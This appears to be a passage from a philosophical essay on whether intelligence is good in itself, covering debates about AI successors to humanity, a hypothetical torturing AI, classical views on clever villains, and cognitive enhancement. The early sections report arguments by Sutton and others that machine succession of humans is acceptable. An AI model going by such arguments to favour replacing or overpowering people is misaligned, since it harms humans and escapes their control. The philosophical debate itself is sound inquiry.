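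But parents are pleased because they expect their children to have good lives. Suppose a couple learned that their daughter, a celebrated physicist, had never felt anything. They might still admire her physics, but they would also feel that they had lost her, or that they had never had a daughter. Moravec's comparison gives us a reason to welcome successors who, like children, can have good lives, but it leaves open whether machines will be able to.

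Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), defended succession in a 2023 talk. He thinks it is inevitable because the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power, which is a form of the selection argument. He also defends it on moral grounds, asking why, if we create beings greater than ourselves, we should want to keep them subservient when we could rejoice in their greatness as an extension of our own. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that we can choose to be proud of such beings as our offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

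Sutton is right that it would be wrong to enslave a being just because it wasn't human. It would be wrong because we would be spoiling the being's own life. A machine that feels nothing may have no such life, in which case controlling it would not wrong it. Choosing to regard our successors with pride would not make them able to feel.

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace argues that people often wrongly infer that "the universe is a valueless void" from "humans are no longer biologically central". Lumpenspace doubts that the human brain is the only thing that can steer a universe towards beauty and understanding. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that the essay doesn't argue that peaceful coexistence is likely, so it gives no assurance that humans would be around to enjoy the beauty.

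This is a good point against caring only about our own species. If the villagers in the third universe were six-legged creatures instead of humans, their contentment would be just as real.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, notes how easily we insult a powerful AI for being greedy when we have similar ambitions. Yudkowsky fears machines that would consume the galaxies, but he would like to fill the galaxies with "sapient and sentient life that looks about itself with wonder". If it's all right for us to use the stars, our objection to successors has to be about what they would use the stars for.

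Carlsmith is harder on people who would side with whatever turned out to be strongest. He finds this attitude in Land, though he thinks very few other accelerationists would go so far. He asks whether it covers the people the strong put in prison camps, and whether it would still apply if the winner were grey goo, a mass of tiny self-copying machines, and it was eating your mother. He adds that physics will eventually defeat everyone and leave only disorder, so anyone who simply wants to be on the winning side should support empty space.

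Lumpenspace could reply that the essay supports intelligence, and supports strength only to the extent that intelligence produces it. That reply is fair, but it means winning can no longer count as a reason to think intelligence is good. The essay then needs another reason why a universe run by successors would be valuable.

### Fragile values and an empty Disneyland

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by minds without our values would contain almost nothing of worth. Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing just one can ruin the result. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that shared almost all our values but never tired of repetition might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, and we would think this future was nearly worthless.

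This is why he claims, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that we can't trust the future to minds "without detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", though he doesn't require those minds to be human. By metamorals he means, roughly, the ways we revise our moral views.

Lumpenspace takes this objection more seriously than any other and divides it into three claims:

- Human values are fragile.
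- Value as such is fragile.
- Intelligence develops independently of values.

Lumpenspace largely accepts the first, doubts the second, and rejects the third. If "value" means exactly what people in the twenty-first century care about, a small change could destroy it. But if value means richer thinking, agency, understanding, beauty and "evaluative structure", many kinds of mind might produce it.

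This reply is effective against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. We can imagine creatures who care about things we have never heard of and whose lives we would be glad they had. They might enjoy changes in water pressure and find all human music boring. It would be odd to call their world almost worthless because it had inherited nothing from us.

But lumpenspace's list leaves out feeling. The machines in the first universe think, pursue aims, understand physics and have elaborate ways of evaluating designs. They might build beautiful things, though nobody would find them beautiful. So they have everything on the list, or nearly everything, and we still don't know why their universe would be better than an empty one. If Yudkowsky's example shows that removing boredom can ruin a future, removing all experience seems at least as likely to ruin it.

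In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological miracles, with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but with no beings who were conscious or whose welfare mattered morally. He called it "a Disneyland without children".

In Bostrom's scenario, this outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose a firm runs on digital minds that enjoy their lunch breaks. A rival removes the breaks and does more work for the same money, so the first firm has to do the same. Later, another firm finds that a mind without any feelings is cheaper still. If feelings cost more than they earn, competition could remove them one at a time while the economy kept growing. We don't know whether feelings work like that, and Bostrom offers the case as a possibility. Still, anyone who expects competition to produce more intelligent minds should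 ask what else it might produce or remove.

Bostrom's image is powerful, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks intelligence has value apart from any benefit. "Nobody benefits" means that nothing in the society is good *for* anyone. Moore thought in 1903 that beauty nobody sees could still be good, and a supporter of intelligence can say the same about theorems nobody sees. That claim still needs a reason, because the usual reasons for praising intelligence, such as medicine and the pleasure of understanding, all involve someone who benefits.

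### Must a value be universal?

In the 2026 discussion, Taylor and a critic, apparently the blogger tsvibt, agreed that it would be good for humans to become much more intelligent, but disagreed about why. The critic thought it would be good because it would happen in the context of human souls, while Taylor thought intelligence is good in general, whether or not a human has it.

The critic's answer resembles an argument about amplifying human intelligence that tsvibt (2025) had made a few months earlier in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. tsvibt argued that it is good for humans to have more power to understand and affect the world and to become more themselves, and that intelligence helps them do this. They can look after their own needs, help the people they love, and invent ways for others to do more. tsvibt allows for exceptions, since people also hurt one another. On this account, intelligence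 is valuable mainly for what it does in people's lives.

The critic also described what a good long-term future might include. Nobody would torture or kill sentient beings, except perhaps in cases that met a very high standard of free choice. Many minds would keep growing and reach out to one another for love, play and conversation. The critic suspected that most other minds wouldn't come to want this, because our wanting it probably depends on accidents of our evolution.

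Taylor was less sure what even our own descendants would want, since they would have thought about it much more than we have. Taylor guessed that they would probably endorse the freely growing minds, but probably would not rule out all killing.

The critic called a value "parochial" if other minds wouldn't converge on it, and asked why that should count against it. Taylor replied that wanting something is different from its being good, and that being good is different from being universal. Seeming good to Taylor doesn't make something good, just as seeming right doesn't make the answer to a sum right. Taylor tends to explain preferences by more general preferences, which leads towards values that don't mention humans.

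The critic accepted that looking for more general principles can correct mistakes, but couldn't see how it would lead anyone to dismiss every value that other minds don't share. The argument also risked being circular. If we favour intelligence because many minds converge on it, and favour what minds converge on because convergence is a sign of intelligence, we have assumed that intelligence is good. Taylor answered that the critic had no ultimate explanation for every preference either, which is true but doesn't make Taylor's position stronger than the critic's.

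A value can be universal because it applies to anyone with the relevant feature, whatever their species, or because every sufficiently intelligent mind would come to hold it. Taylor's case looks stronger if we don't separate these two meanings.

In the first sense, "intelligence is good" is no more universal than "contentment is good", which applies to humans, dogs and six-legged creatures that sing. The critic's view can be universal too if it says that intelligence is good in any being that can love, play and care how its life goes, without mentioning humans. This keeps the context the critic thinks is important and avoids favouring our own species.

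In the second sense, intelligence may have an advantage, because minds with very different goals would probably seek it. But they would probably seek energy too. If they all seek something because it's useful to them, we learn that it is a good means.

Taylor's best example is the clever dog, since Taylor cares more about humans than about other animals largely because humans think better. A dog as clever as a person could joke with its owner, plan for its old age and dread a visit to the vet days in advance. We would have many new reasons to care about it, but making it that clever would change much more than its ability to solve problems.

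A chess program is a better test because we can improve its ability and change little else. A program that beats the world champion is far better at chess than one that loses to a child, but nobody feels guiltier about switching it off. A defender of intelligence could say that the program isn't intelligent in the relevant sense because it can only play chess. The machines in the first universe aren't limited to one kind of problem, but people who feel nothing is lost when the chess program stops may feel the same about those machines.

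### The torturing AI

The critic then asked whether Taylor could imagine valuing a being equally at every level of intelligence. Taylor found this awkward, but suggested a being that became more of a nuisance as it got smarter, which cancelled out the value of its added intelligence. When the critic asked about a being that gained value more slowly than humans do, Taylor suggested that humans might produce better art as they got smarter, while some other species might improve less. In both answers, something besides intelligence also affects how much Taylor likes the being.

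Finally, the critic asked about a being that became *less* valuable as it got smarter, even if it got smarter without limit. Taylor gave two possible examples. One is an AI that tortures people, which Taylor would not want to become more intelligent. The other is an AI that tries to hold back as much of the universe as possible, for instance by killing all the aliens.

Taylor doesn't concede very much with the second example. Someone who ranked intelligence above everything else could also object to an AI that killed the aliens, because there might be less intelligence in the universe afterwards. But if the AI tortures its victims, we can suppose that they were never going to discover anything, and that the AI's growing intelligence more than makes up for any loss of theirs. Taylor's reason for wanting the AI to stay as it is must then be the torture.

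Taylor added that we should ask how realistic the case is, and that these were casual judgments of liking, not a philosophical theory. But a claim about what is good in itself has to cover unrealistic cases too, which is why Moore could test such a claim with an imaginary universe. The case also isn't entirely unrealistic, since human torturers have learned to torture more effectively.

If intelligence outranked every other good, we should want the torturing AI to become smarter however much its victims suffered. Taylor doesn't want this, so intelligence can be at most a pro tanto good. This is consistent with Taylor's claim that intelligence is good other things being equal, but it is a problem for anyone who adopts Land's standpoint of intelligence optimisation.

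The concession also doesn't show that intelligence is even a pro tanto good, because three different views explain why we wouldn't want the AI to improve. Perhaps the torturer's intelligence has some value, but the suffering outweighs it. Perhaps it has no value in a mind like that, just as Kant thought a wicked person's happiness has none. Or perhaps intelligence is only ever valuable as a means, and here it is a means to something terrible.

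To tell them apart, suppose we gave the torturer a talent for number theory. The torturer would work on problems between victims, nobody would read the results, and the talent would make it no better or worse at torture. If intelligence is a pro tanto good in any mind, this would make the world slightly better. Many people would say it made no difference, and some would find it faintly disgusting.

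Disgust at the torturer may distort that judgment, so the machines in the first universe are a better test. Because they hurt nobody, nothing outweighs whatever value their intelligence has. If intelligence is valuable by its own nature, their universe must be at least slightly better than the empty one. People who think neither universe is better may still value intelligence for its own sake in a villager, a clever dog or a friend, just as a museum can treasure Lincoln's pen without treasuring every pen.

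## The clever villain in Plato, Aristotle and Kant

The torturing AI is a new version of an old example. Greek philosophers knew that bad people could be clever, and they asked what that cleverness was worth.

In Plato's *Euthydemus* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates questions a boy called Cleinias about wealth, health, beauty and other things people call good. They agree that using such a thing wrongly is worse than leaving it alone. A carpenter needs knowledge to use wood well, and Socrates thinks people likewise need knowledge to use money or strength well.

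He then asks who would do least harm without sense. A poor man does less than a rich one, a weak man less than a strong one, and a slow man less than a quick one. Whoever does less makes fewer mistakes, so a fool is better off poor, weak and slow. Socrates concludes that the so-called goods are greater evils than their opposites when ignorance guides them, because they serve a bad guide more effectively, and greater goods when wisdom guides them. In themselves they are worth nothing, and only wisdom is good.

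Socrates lists quickness, along with sharp sight and hearing, among the things that need a guide. So at least part of what we call intelligence needs a guide and is distinct from wisdom.

The argument about mistakes is weaker than it looks, since someone who does less also helps less. A slow nurse with no sense may give fewer wrong injections than a quick one, but also fewer right ones. The conclusion also goes too far, because Socrates has shown only that strength can be dangerous, not that it is worthless. A strong man can do more damage than a weak man, but his strength might still be worth a little in itself.

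In Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in the 1930s, Socrates compares gifted souls to vigorous seeds. The more vigorous a seed is, the further it falls short of its proper growth in the wrong soil or season. In the same way, he says, the most gifted souls become worse than everyone else under a bad education, and great crimes come from vigorous natures spoiled by their upbringing.

Plato describes a boy who learns quickly, remembers everything, and is also brave, rich, tall and handsome. His relatives and fellow citizens flatter him because they hope to use his power later. He begins to think he could manage the affairs of the whole world. If someone quietly tells him that he has no sense, and that he will have to work like a slave to get any, he is unlikely to listen. If he does listen, his flatterers will do anything to win him back, including taking his teacher to court.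 Shorey thinks Plato probably had in mind Alcibiades, the brilliant Athenian general who went over to Sparta during its war with Athens.

Socrates adds that a small nature never does anything great, either good or bad. This is too strong, because a dull signalman who falls asleep can kill two hundred people. The claim is much more plausible for crimes that take planning, such as organising a coup.

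### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Suppose two accountants notice the same flaw in the deeds to an elderly client's house. One corrects it, and the other uses it to take the house so skillfully that the client thanks her.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls what the two accountants share "cleverness", the ability to hit whatever target we have set ourselves. We praise it if the target is noble, and otherwise it is "mere smartness". Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the ability to see which targets are worth hitting. Aristotle thinks only a good person can see this, because wickedness deceives us about the ends from which our reasoning starts.

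According to Aristotle, a clever bad man, such as a thief, can reason correctly about means and get exactly what he was after, but what he gets is a great evil for himself.

Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from skill. In a craft, it is better to make a mistake on purpose than by accident. A pianist who plays wrong notes to make children laugh is a better pianist than one who can't help it. With practical wisdom it is the other way round, since someone who knowingly betrays a friend has less of it than someone who does so by mistake. By this test, intelligence in the sense of problem-solving capacity is more like a craft, because a chess master who loses to a child on purpose is no less intelligent for it.

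Aristotle thinks good character isn't enough without understanding. He compares natural courage or kindness to a strong body that cannot see, whose strength makes it fall harder when it stumbles. He also thinks practical wisdom is worth choosing for itself, a claim he doesn't make about cleverness. His reason is that practical wisdom is the excellence of a part of the soul, so it is worth choosing even if it produces nothing.

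Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known as the *Groundwork*, with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are good in many respects, but they can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is bad. Kant says the same about self-control and calm deliberation, which he thinks the ancients praised too freely. A villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and it also "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes".

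How dangerous a villain is depends on the harm he might do, but the word "directly" suggests that the cool villain would be more abominable even if he did no more harm. One man might break a stranger's arm in a bar, two seconds after an insult. Another might choose a stranger, follow him for a week, break his arm and then go out to dinner. Most people would find the second man worse, even though the injuries are identical.

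His coolness may make the act worse, or we may just learn more about him from it, since he had a week to reconsider and the man in the bar had almost no time. The second explanation seems to account for much of the reaction. If so, the coolness is evidence of a bad will and adds little badness of its own.

Kant differs from Socrates about how much understanding a good person needs. He says a person needs no "far-reaching penetration" to see what they ought to do. Someone tempted to make a promise they won't keep only has to ask whether they could want everyone in difficulty to do the same. They couldn't, because nobody would believe promises any more. Kant also says a good will keeps its whole worth even when it achieves nothing, provided the person has used every means they have.

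This gives Kant a reason to admire some people who are dumb in the direction of intelligence. A slow student who struggles through a pharmacology textbook because patients will depend on it has the good will that Kant values most, even if the student fails the exam. The same struggle would have none of this value if the student wanted to learn how to poison people, because the value comes from the will.

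### The Socratic reply

Socrates could answer that the thieving accountant isn't really very intelligent. On his view, everyone wants a good life and doing wrong makes the wrongdoer's own life worse, so a thief must have misunderstood what is good for her. She knows a great deal about property law, but she thinks a house is worth more than honesty, which is as much a mistake as a wrong total. Someone who understood everything would not make it. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that no troop of evils could follow where truth leads.

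Some villains fit this description. A man who cheats his partners for thirty years and then has nobody to spend the money with has plainly misjudged something. But other thieves seem to die rich and contented, and it is hard to show that they would have been better off honest. People also do things they believe are bad for them, such as smoking. Aristotle thought Socrates was right that the virtues need practical wisdom, but wrong that they are simply kinds of knowledge.

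Even if Socrates is right, he has widened "intelligence" from problem-solving capacity to include knowing which goals are worth reaching. Full intelligence in this wider sense does bring good ends with it, but only by definition. Calling the accountant clever but not intelligent leaves her client without a house and makes her no easier to catch, because she still has the narrower ability.

The wider meaning of intelligence also doesn't help anyone who wants to praise intelligence in the narrower sense. If a drug made the accountant twice as good at solving problems, the Socratic reply gives no reason to think it would also give her the understanding she lacks. Whether cleverer people behave better is an empirical question. In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates himself puts quickness among the things that wisdom has to guide, so he can hardly argue that quickness is good because wisdom is.

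### What is the villain's intelligence worth?

Suppose the clever accountant has a dull colleague. He steals a house too, but manages it only because his client leaves the signed deeds on his desk. The two clients suffer equally, so we can score the harm to each as −200. Suppose also that the clever accountant's intelligence, if it has value here, is worth 10, and that her colleague has so little that it counts as 0.

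On the additive account, the clever thief's intelligence keeps its value, but the harm she does outweighs it. If the harm counts as −200 and her intelligence as +10, the total is −190, compared with −200 for a dull thief who does the same harm, so the world is better by 10 if the thief is clever. On the conditional account, intelligence has value only when a good will directs it, so hers is worth nothing and both totals are −200.

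In practice, the harm would rarely be equal. If the clever accountant's skill let her rob two clients, the harm would be −400, and her total would be −390 on the additive account and −400 on the other, both far worse than −200. Someone who holds the additive account can therefore agree with everything Plato and Kant say about the danger of clever villains. The two accounts lead to different choices only in rather odd cases, such as deciding whether to make a thief more intelligent for its own sake when doing so would add less than 10 to the harm.

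The additive result sounds wrong to many people. It wouldn't console the client to learn that the woman who robbed him was brilliant. But his reaction doesn't settle much, because it wouldn't console him to hear that a healthy child was born in Peru that morning either, and that may still be a good thing.

When people say a master forger wasted his talent, they may mean only that he could have done something useful with it. The remark need not imply that talent is valuable even in a forger, since we also talk about wasting flour, and nobody thinks flour is good in itself.

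Socrates and Kant both lean towards the conditional account. Socrates says the so-called goods have no worth in themselves, and Kant says that qualities like self-control have no unconditional value and always presuppose a good will. But their examples mostly show that such qualities can do harm, which both the conditional account and its rival can explain. The exception is Kant's remark about the villain's coolness, which he thinks makes the villain directly worse. Neither account, as it stands, explains this, because neither implies that a clever thief is worse than a dull one who does the same harm.

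### How a whole can be worse than its parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object is very good, even though a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value and merely being conscious of something may have little or none. He called wholes like this organic unities.

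Moore insisted that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. A whole can have value that its parts lack, just as two stones are two in number though neither stone is two.

In *The Ideal*, he distinguished a thing's value "as a whole", which comes only from the combination, from its value "on the whole", which is the final total:

value on the whole = sum of the values of the parts + value as a whole

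Moore's example is retributive punishment, which combines wickedness and pain. Suppose the criminal's wickedness is worth −50 and the pain of the punishment −20. If combining them adds 30, the total is −40, which is still bad but better than the −50 of unpunished wickedness. Moore saw no reason to think such a whole was ever positively good, but he thought adding one evil to another could sometimes make things better.

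A combination can also make things worse. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman 2015) discusses John, who takes pleasure in Mary's pain. If John's being pleased is worth +5 but his being pleased *at Mary's pain* is worth −10, then on Moore's formula the combination must contribute −15. Mary's actual pain can't account for the difference, because John's pleasure would still be malicious if he were mistaken and she were comfortable.

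Roderick Chisholm said that in such cases the whole "defeats" the value of the part, and he distinguished this from outweighing it. Zimmerman separates three degrees of defeat. The pleasure might make the whole less good than the pleasure alone, not good at all, or bad. Moore believed that a villain's delight in successful hatred makes the hatred more vile, and in *The Ideal* he added that enjoying something evil is worse if we know that it is evil. Socrates would expect that knowledge to stop the enjoyment.

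We can now score the accountants in more ways:

| | Harm | Intelligence | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull thief | −200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| Clever thief, additive account | −200 | +10 | 0 | −190 |
| Clever thief, conditional account | −200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| Clever thief, Moore's account with a slightly bad combination | −200 | +10 | −10 | −200 |
| Clever thief, Moore's account with a worse combination | −200 | +10 | −25 | −215 |

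The last row fits Kant's remark, although Kant didn't explain it this way. A conditional account could reach the same total by scoring intelligence at −15 in a thief. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, showed that Moore's way of counting and the conditional way, which he finds in Korsgaard, can always reach the same conclusions about overall value.

If the clever thief's world is no better than the dull thief's, the simple additive account is wrong, but it doesn't follow that her intelligence is worthless. It may be worth 10 even though it is part of a combination worth −10. To find out, we have to consider intelligence apart from villains, as in the isolation test.

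Philosophers still disagree about which way of counting is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that Moore wanted to protect the idea that a thing's value as an end depends only on its own nature. Anyone who thinks a museum can rightly treasure Lincoln's pen for its history has already rejected that idea, and can say more simply that pleasure is usually good but not when it is malicious. *Two kinds of holism about values* sides with Moore against Jonathan Dancy, who thinks the parts of a whole can change in value. One of its reasons is that Moore's view needs fewer values, since each part has just one.

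If the parts can change in value, we also have to ask which part changed. If the clever thief's world is worth −200, her intelligence may have dropped from 10 to 0, or the theft may have become 10 points worse because a clever person committed it. Both explanations give the same total, so we can't use it to decide between them. Moore's account avoids this choice, but its −10 looks chosen to get the right answer. On either account, we need to explain why intelligence and theft are worth less together than the sum of their values apart. Perhaps the reason is that the accountant used her understanding of what the house meant to her client to get it from him.

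Zimmerman doubts that there are any organic unities, though he agrees that malicious pleasure is bad. One way to avoid them is to refuse to assign a value to "John is pleased" until we know what he is pleased about. We could likewise refuse to assign a value to "she is intelligent" until we know what she does with her intelligence. Then there would be no separate value for the combination to defeat, but we would also have to give up the claim that intelligence is good wherever it occurs.

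### A villain who becomes cleverer

Suppose the dull accountant takes evening classes and gains one point of intelligence a year for ten years, while the harm he does stays at −200. On the additive account, the world gets slightly better each year, and the total rises to −190. On the conditional account, the total stays at −200. If the combination subtracts 2.5 for every point of intelligence, as in the last row of the table, the total falls by 1.5 a year and ends at −215.

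If each point of intelligence also helps him do 5 more points of harm, the yearly change is −4 on the additive account, −5 on the conditional account and −6.5 on that version of Moore's, so all three count against the classes.

These figures include value for the intelligence he has gained, but none for the fact that he is gaining it. One might add some value for the improvement itself. Chappell observes in *Value Holism* that many of us would rather start out miserable and die happy than the reverse, though part of the reason may be that remembering better days makes present drudgery feel worse. An improving life might be an organic unity, worth more than the sum of its moments. But that example is about how well a life is going, so a preference for lives that improve gives us no obvious reason to be pleased that a thief is getting better at theft.

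In the *Republic*, Plato describes a man who learns for years in the wrong way. The man keeps a huge, strong animal, and by living with it he learns when it is fierce or gentle, how to approach it and which noises calm it. He calls this knowledge wisdom, and he calls whatever pleases the animal good and whatever annoys it bad. The keeper stands for teachers who study what crowds like to hear and pass it on as wisdom.

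The keeper learns to predict the animal better each year, and nothing suggests that he is lazy or refuses correction. But he never finds out whether what the animal wants is good, and he could not learn this from more practice with it. The gifted boy's critic recommends a different kind of work, the slavish effort to get the sense the boy lacks. Plato admires that effort, so he agrees with Land that a person with little sense should struggle for more, but he does not agree that every struggle to become cleverer is good.

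Suppose that after his ten years of classes the accountant is ashamed of himself. He gives back the house and spends his evenings helping pensioners with their tax forms. On the additive account, his intelligence is worth 10, as it was before. On the conditional account, it goes from 0 to 10 when his will becomes good, although he has learned nothing new about tax. The classes he took as a thief had no value as ends at the time, but they have turned out to be useful to the pensioners.

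## Making people cleverer without making them better

The dull accountant needed ten years of evening classes to become cleverer. A drug or a genetic change might one day make millions of people cleverer in much less time. Philosophers call this cognitive enhancement, and they disagree about whether it would be wise if people's morals stayed the same.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned in "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" (2008) that it could help somebody destroy the world. Their most persistent critic, John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument, which goes roughly like this:

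1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do the same amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, a few people will want to.
4. We can't yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, and probably won't be able to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until we find a way to improve people's morals too.

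They want researchers to look for drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

Harris took Persson and Savulescu to be betting against science as a whole. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they reply that their words "in one respect" leave room for science to do more good than harm. But they also mention a stronger claim from a later paper, where they speculate that technology became worse all things considered about half a century ago, when it gave people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that it will stay that way until we can handle those means responsibly. Even so, they don't want to halt cognitive enhancement, because we may need it to discover how to improve morals in time.

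### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu think it is generally easier to harm people than to help them.

Harris finds the claim absurd. Someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save hundreds of children in a minute. In December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa tackled a man who was trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on it. That is about nine times the number killed by the gunman at Virginia Tech in 2007, whom Persson and Savulescu had used as an example.

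They reply that Schuringa needed a bomber, whereas the driver needs only a car and a busy street. They admit that most people in rich countries could save over a thousand lives by donating to good charities throughout their lifetimes, but only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the charities. They say that for a fair comparison, we should imagine "harm agencies" that take donations and kill people cheaply.

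This seems right about opportunities, but their other argument is weaker. They say that a killer takes away a person's whole future, but a rescuer can't claim credit for that future because it also depends on countless other things, such as food and nobody else killing the person later. Yet they define benefiting someone as making that person better off than they would have been without the action. By that definition, a swimmer who saves a drowning child who then lives for seventy years has benefited the child by all seventy years, which is as much as a murderer would have taken.

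Even if harming is easier, more intelligence might not widen the gap. As evidence that harming is easier, Persson and Savulescu note that English settlers spread smallpox with infected blankets, while protecting people from it took a vaccine and sophisticated research. But the example also suggests that knowledge helps defenders more, because the attackers needed hardly any.

New diseases are different because an attacker needs the knowledge as much as a defender does. In a 2013 public debate, later published as *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu 2015), Harris described two laboratories that had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air. The scientists wanted to prepare for a mutation that might happen naturally, but a terrorist could copy their method.

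Defences can also catch up with threats. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu cited Ebola as a disease with no practical vaccine, because the best candidate had worked only in monkeys, and only when given within half an hour of exposure. In 2019 regulators in Europe and the United States approved a vaccine against the deadliest species of the virus.

### The arithmetic of catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu expect that this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth. Suppose each person with that power has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in the next ten years, and that their decisions are independent. If *N* people have the power, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

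1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% for 10,000 people and about 63% for a million. It isn't 100% for a million because one catastrophe is only the average, and there might be none. Nobody in the example has become any worse, but the risk rises because more people can do what only a few could before.

But the same increase in intelligence would produce more epidemiologists and better detectives. If they stop 99 out of 100 attempts, each person's chance of causing a catastrophe falls to one in a hundred million.

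| People with the power | No new defences | Defences stop 90% of attempts | Defences stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

If the number of dangerous people grows a hundredfold and defences stop 99% of their attempts, the risk is therefore about the same as from the original 10,000 with no new defences. If the defences stop only 90%, the risk is about ten times as high. Which of these is realistic depends on the weapon, because a vaccine may stop a virus but nothing comparable stops a nuclear bomb.

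Harris also complains that the argument is nearly all about wicked people. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that somebody merely incompetent could cause a disaster. Asteroids and natural pandemics can cause one without any human involvement. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* adds that enhanced people would probably help everyone else by speeding up science and making such threats easier to deal with.

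Suppose the chance of a natural catastrophe is 10% and the chance of a deliberate one is 1%. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9%. If cleverer scientists cut the natural risk to 2%, while cleverer terrorists raise the deliberate risk to 5%, the total falls to 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. The enhancement makes deliberate catastrophe five times as likely, as Persson and Savulescu feared, but lowers the overall risk. If the scientists reduced the natural risk by much less, the overall risk would rise.

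In this calculation, moral enhancement would lower each person's chance of causing a catastrophe. If it halved that chance for a million people who had no new defences, the overall risk would fall from 63% to 39%, which would be a great improvement but still uncomfortably high.

It might not achieve even this, because the one-in-a-million figure is an average. Most people may have no chance of using such a weapon, while a handful are almost certain to. An audience member at the 2013 debate pointed out that the people who chose to become more moral would mostly be those already reluctant to do wrong. If the few dangerous people refused, improving everyone else would barely reduce the risk. Savulescu accepted that no treatment would ever reach all seven billion people, and said that all we can do is change the probabilities.

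### Harris on reasoning and morals

Harris believes that improving people's reasoning is the most reliable way to improve their morals. He claims that many of our worst attitudes contain factual mistakes, and that better thinking can remove them. This differs from the Socratic view that wrongdoing is ignorance, because Harris admits that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should.

Racism is his main example. He doubts that an aversion to a racial group is like an aversion to spiders. Racists usually believe false things about the people they dislike, or generalise recklessly from a few cases, and someone who reasons better is more likely to notice these mistakes. He adds that racism has declined dramatically over the past century without any biological treatment.

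Persson and Savulescu agree that learning the truth helps, but argue that it is not enough. A person can know that racism is false and still feel hostile towards strangers. They suspect that this hostility often lies under a polite surface until something like a shortage brings it out, and they cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also think morals have improved very little compared with technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates.

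Each side has examples that support it. A doctor might give some patients too little pain relief because she wrongly believes they feel less pain. If she becomes better at judging evidence, she may discover her mistake and treat them properly. But an official who takes bribes already knows it is wrong, and if he becomes cleverer, he may just get better at hiding the money.

The decline of racism is also weaker evidence than Harris suggests. He attributes the decline to education, knowledge, public disapproval and legislation. Disapproval and legislation can change how people behave without improving their reasoning. Some of the education he has in mind teaches children to imagine being on the receiving end of what they do, which sounds more like moral training than raising their intelligence.

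It can be hard to say whether a treatment is a moral or a cognitive enhancement. In the 2013 debate, Savulescu called Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, partly a moral enhancer because it helps children control their impulses and makes some of them less violent. Harris valued it more as a cognitive enhancer because it helps the same children concentrate and do better at school.

*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement (2014)* argues that making people cleverer can't be cleanly separated from making them better, since anyone who wants to improve a person's mind must also aim at certain moral goods that a flourishing mind needs. That may be true of a good teacher, but it is less plausible for a company that sells a memory pill, which could work equally well for a nurse and a blackmailer.

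Harris has a better point when he asks whether we would know which moral feelings to strengthen. More sympathy might make us rush to someone who has fallen in front of us and forget people in greater need whom we can't see. Less aggression might leave a mother unable to defend her child. He thinks in a connected world we mainly need to extend our concern to distant strangers, which takes imagination and some understanding of what will help them. Persson and Savulescu can accept most of this. They answer that anger should be proportionate and that a stronger sense of justice would help keep it so.

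Other philosophers have objected that delay would defeat its own purpose. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that moral enhancement may depend on the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu fear, and Gordon and Ragonese make a similar case in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Persson and Savulescu told Harris in 2011 that there is no need to choose, since cleverer scientists could spend some of their time looking for ways to make people better. This seems sensible, but it means relying for a while on scientists who are cleverer but no better than before.

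### Would less intelligence be better?

People who oppose cognitive enhancement seldom want everyone to become less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, think this should make us suspicious of their opposition. If more intelligence would be bad and less would also be bad, then humanity must already have the best amount, or at least an amount where any small change would make things worse. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since few of the many possible levels would fit that description.

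They suspect that the opponents are really moved by status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever we have now. In one study they describe, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable power, and about 60% of them chose to keep it, while under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their unreliable service and under 6% wanted the reliable one.

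The reversal test checks for status quo bias. When people think that changing something in one direction would have bad overall consequences, we ask them about a change in the other direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than either alternative. If they can't, they are probably biased.

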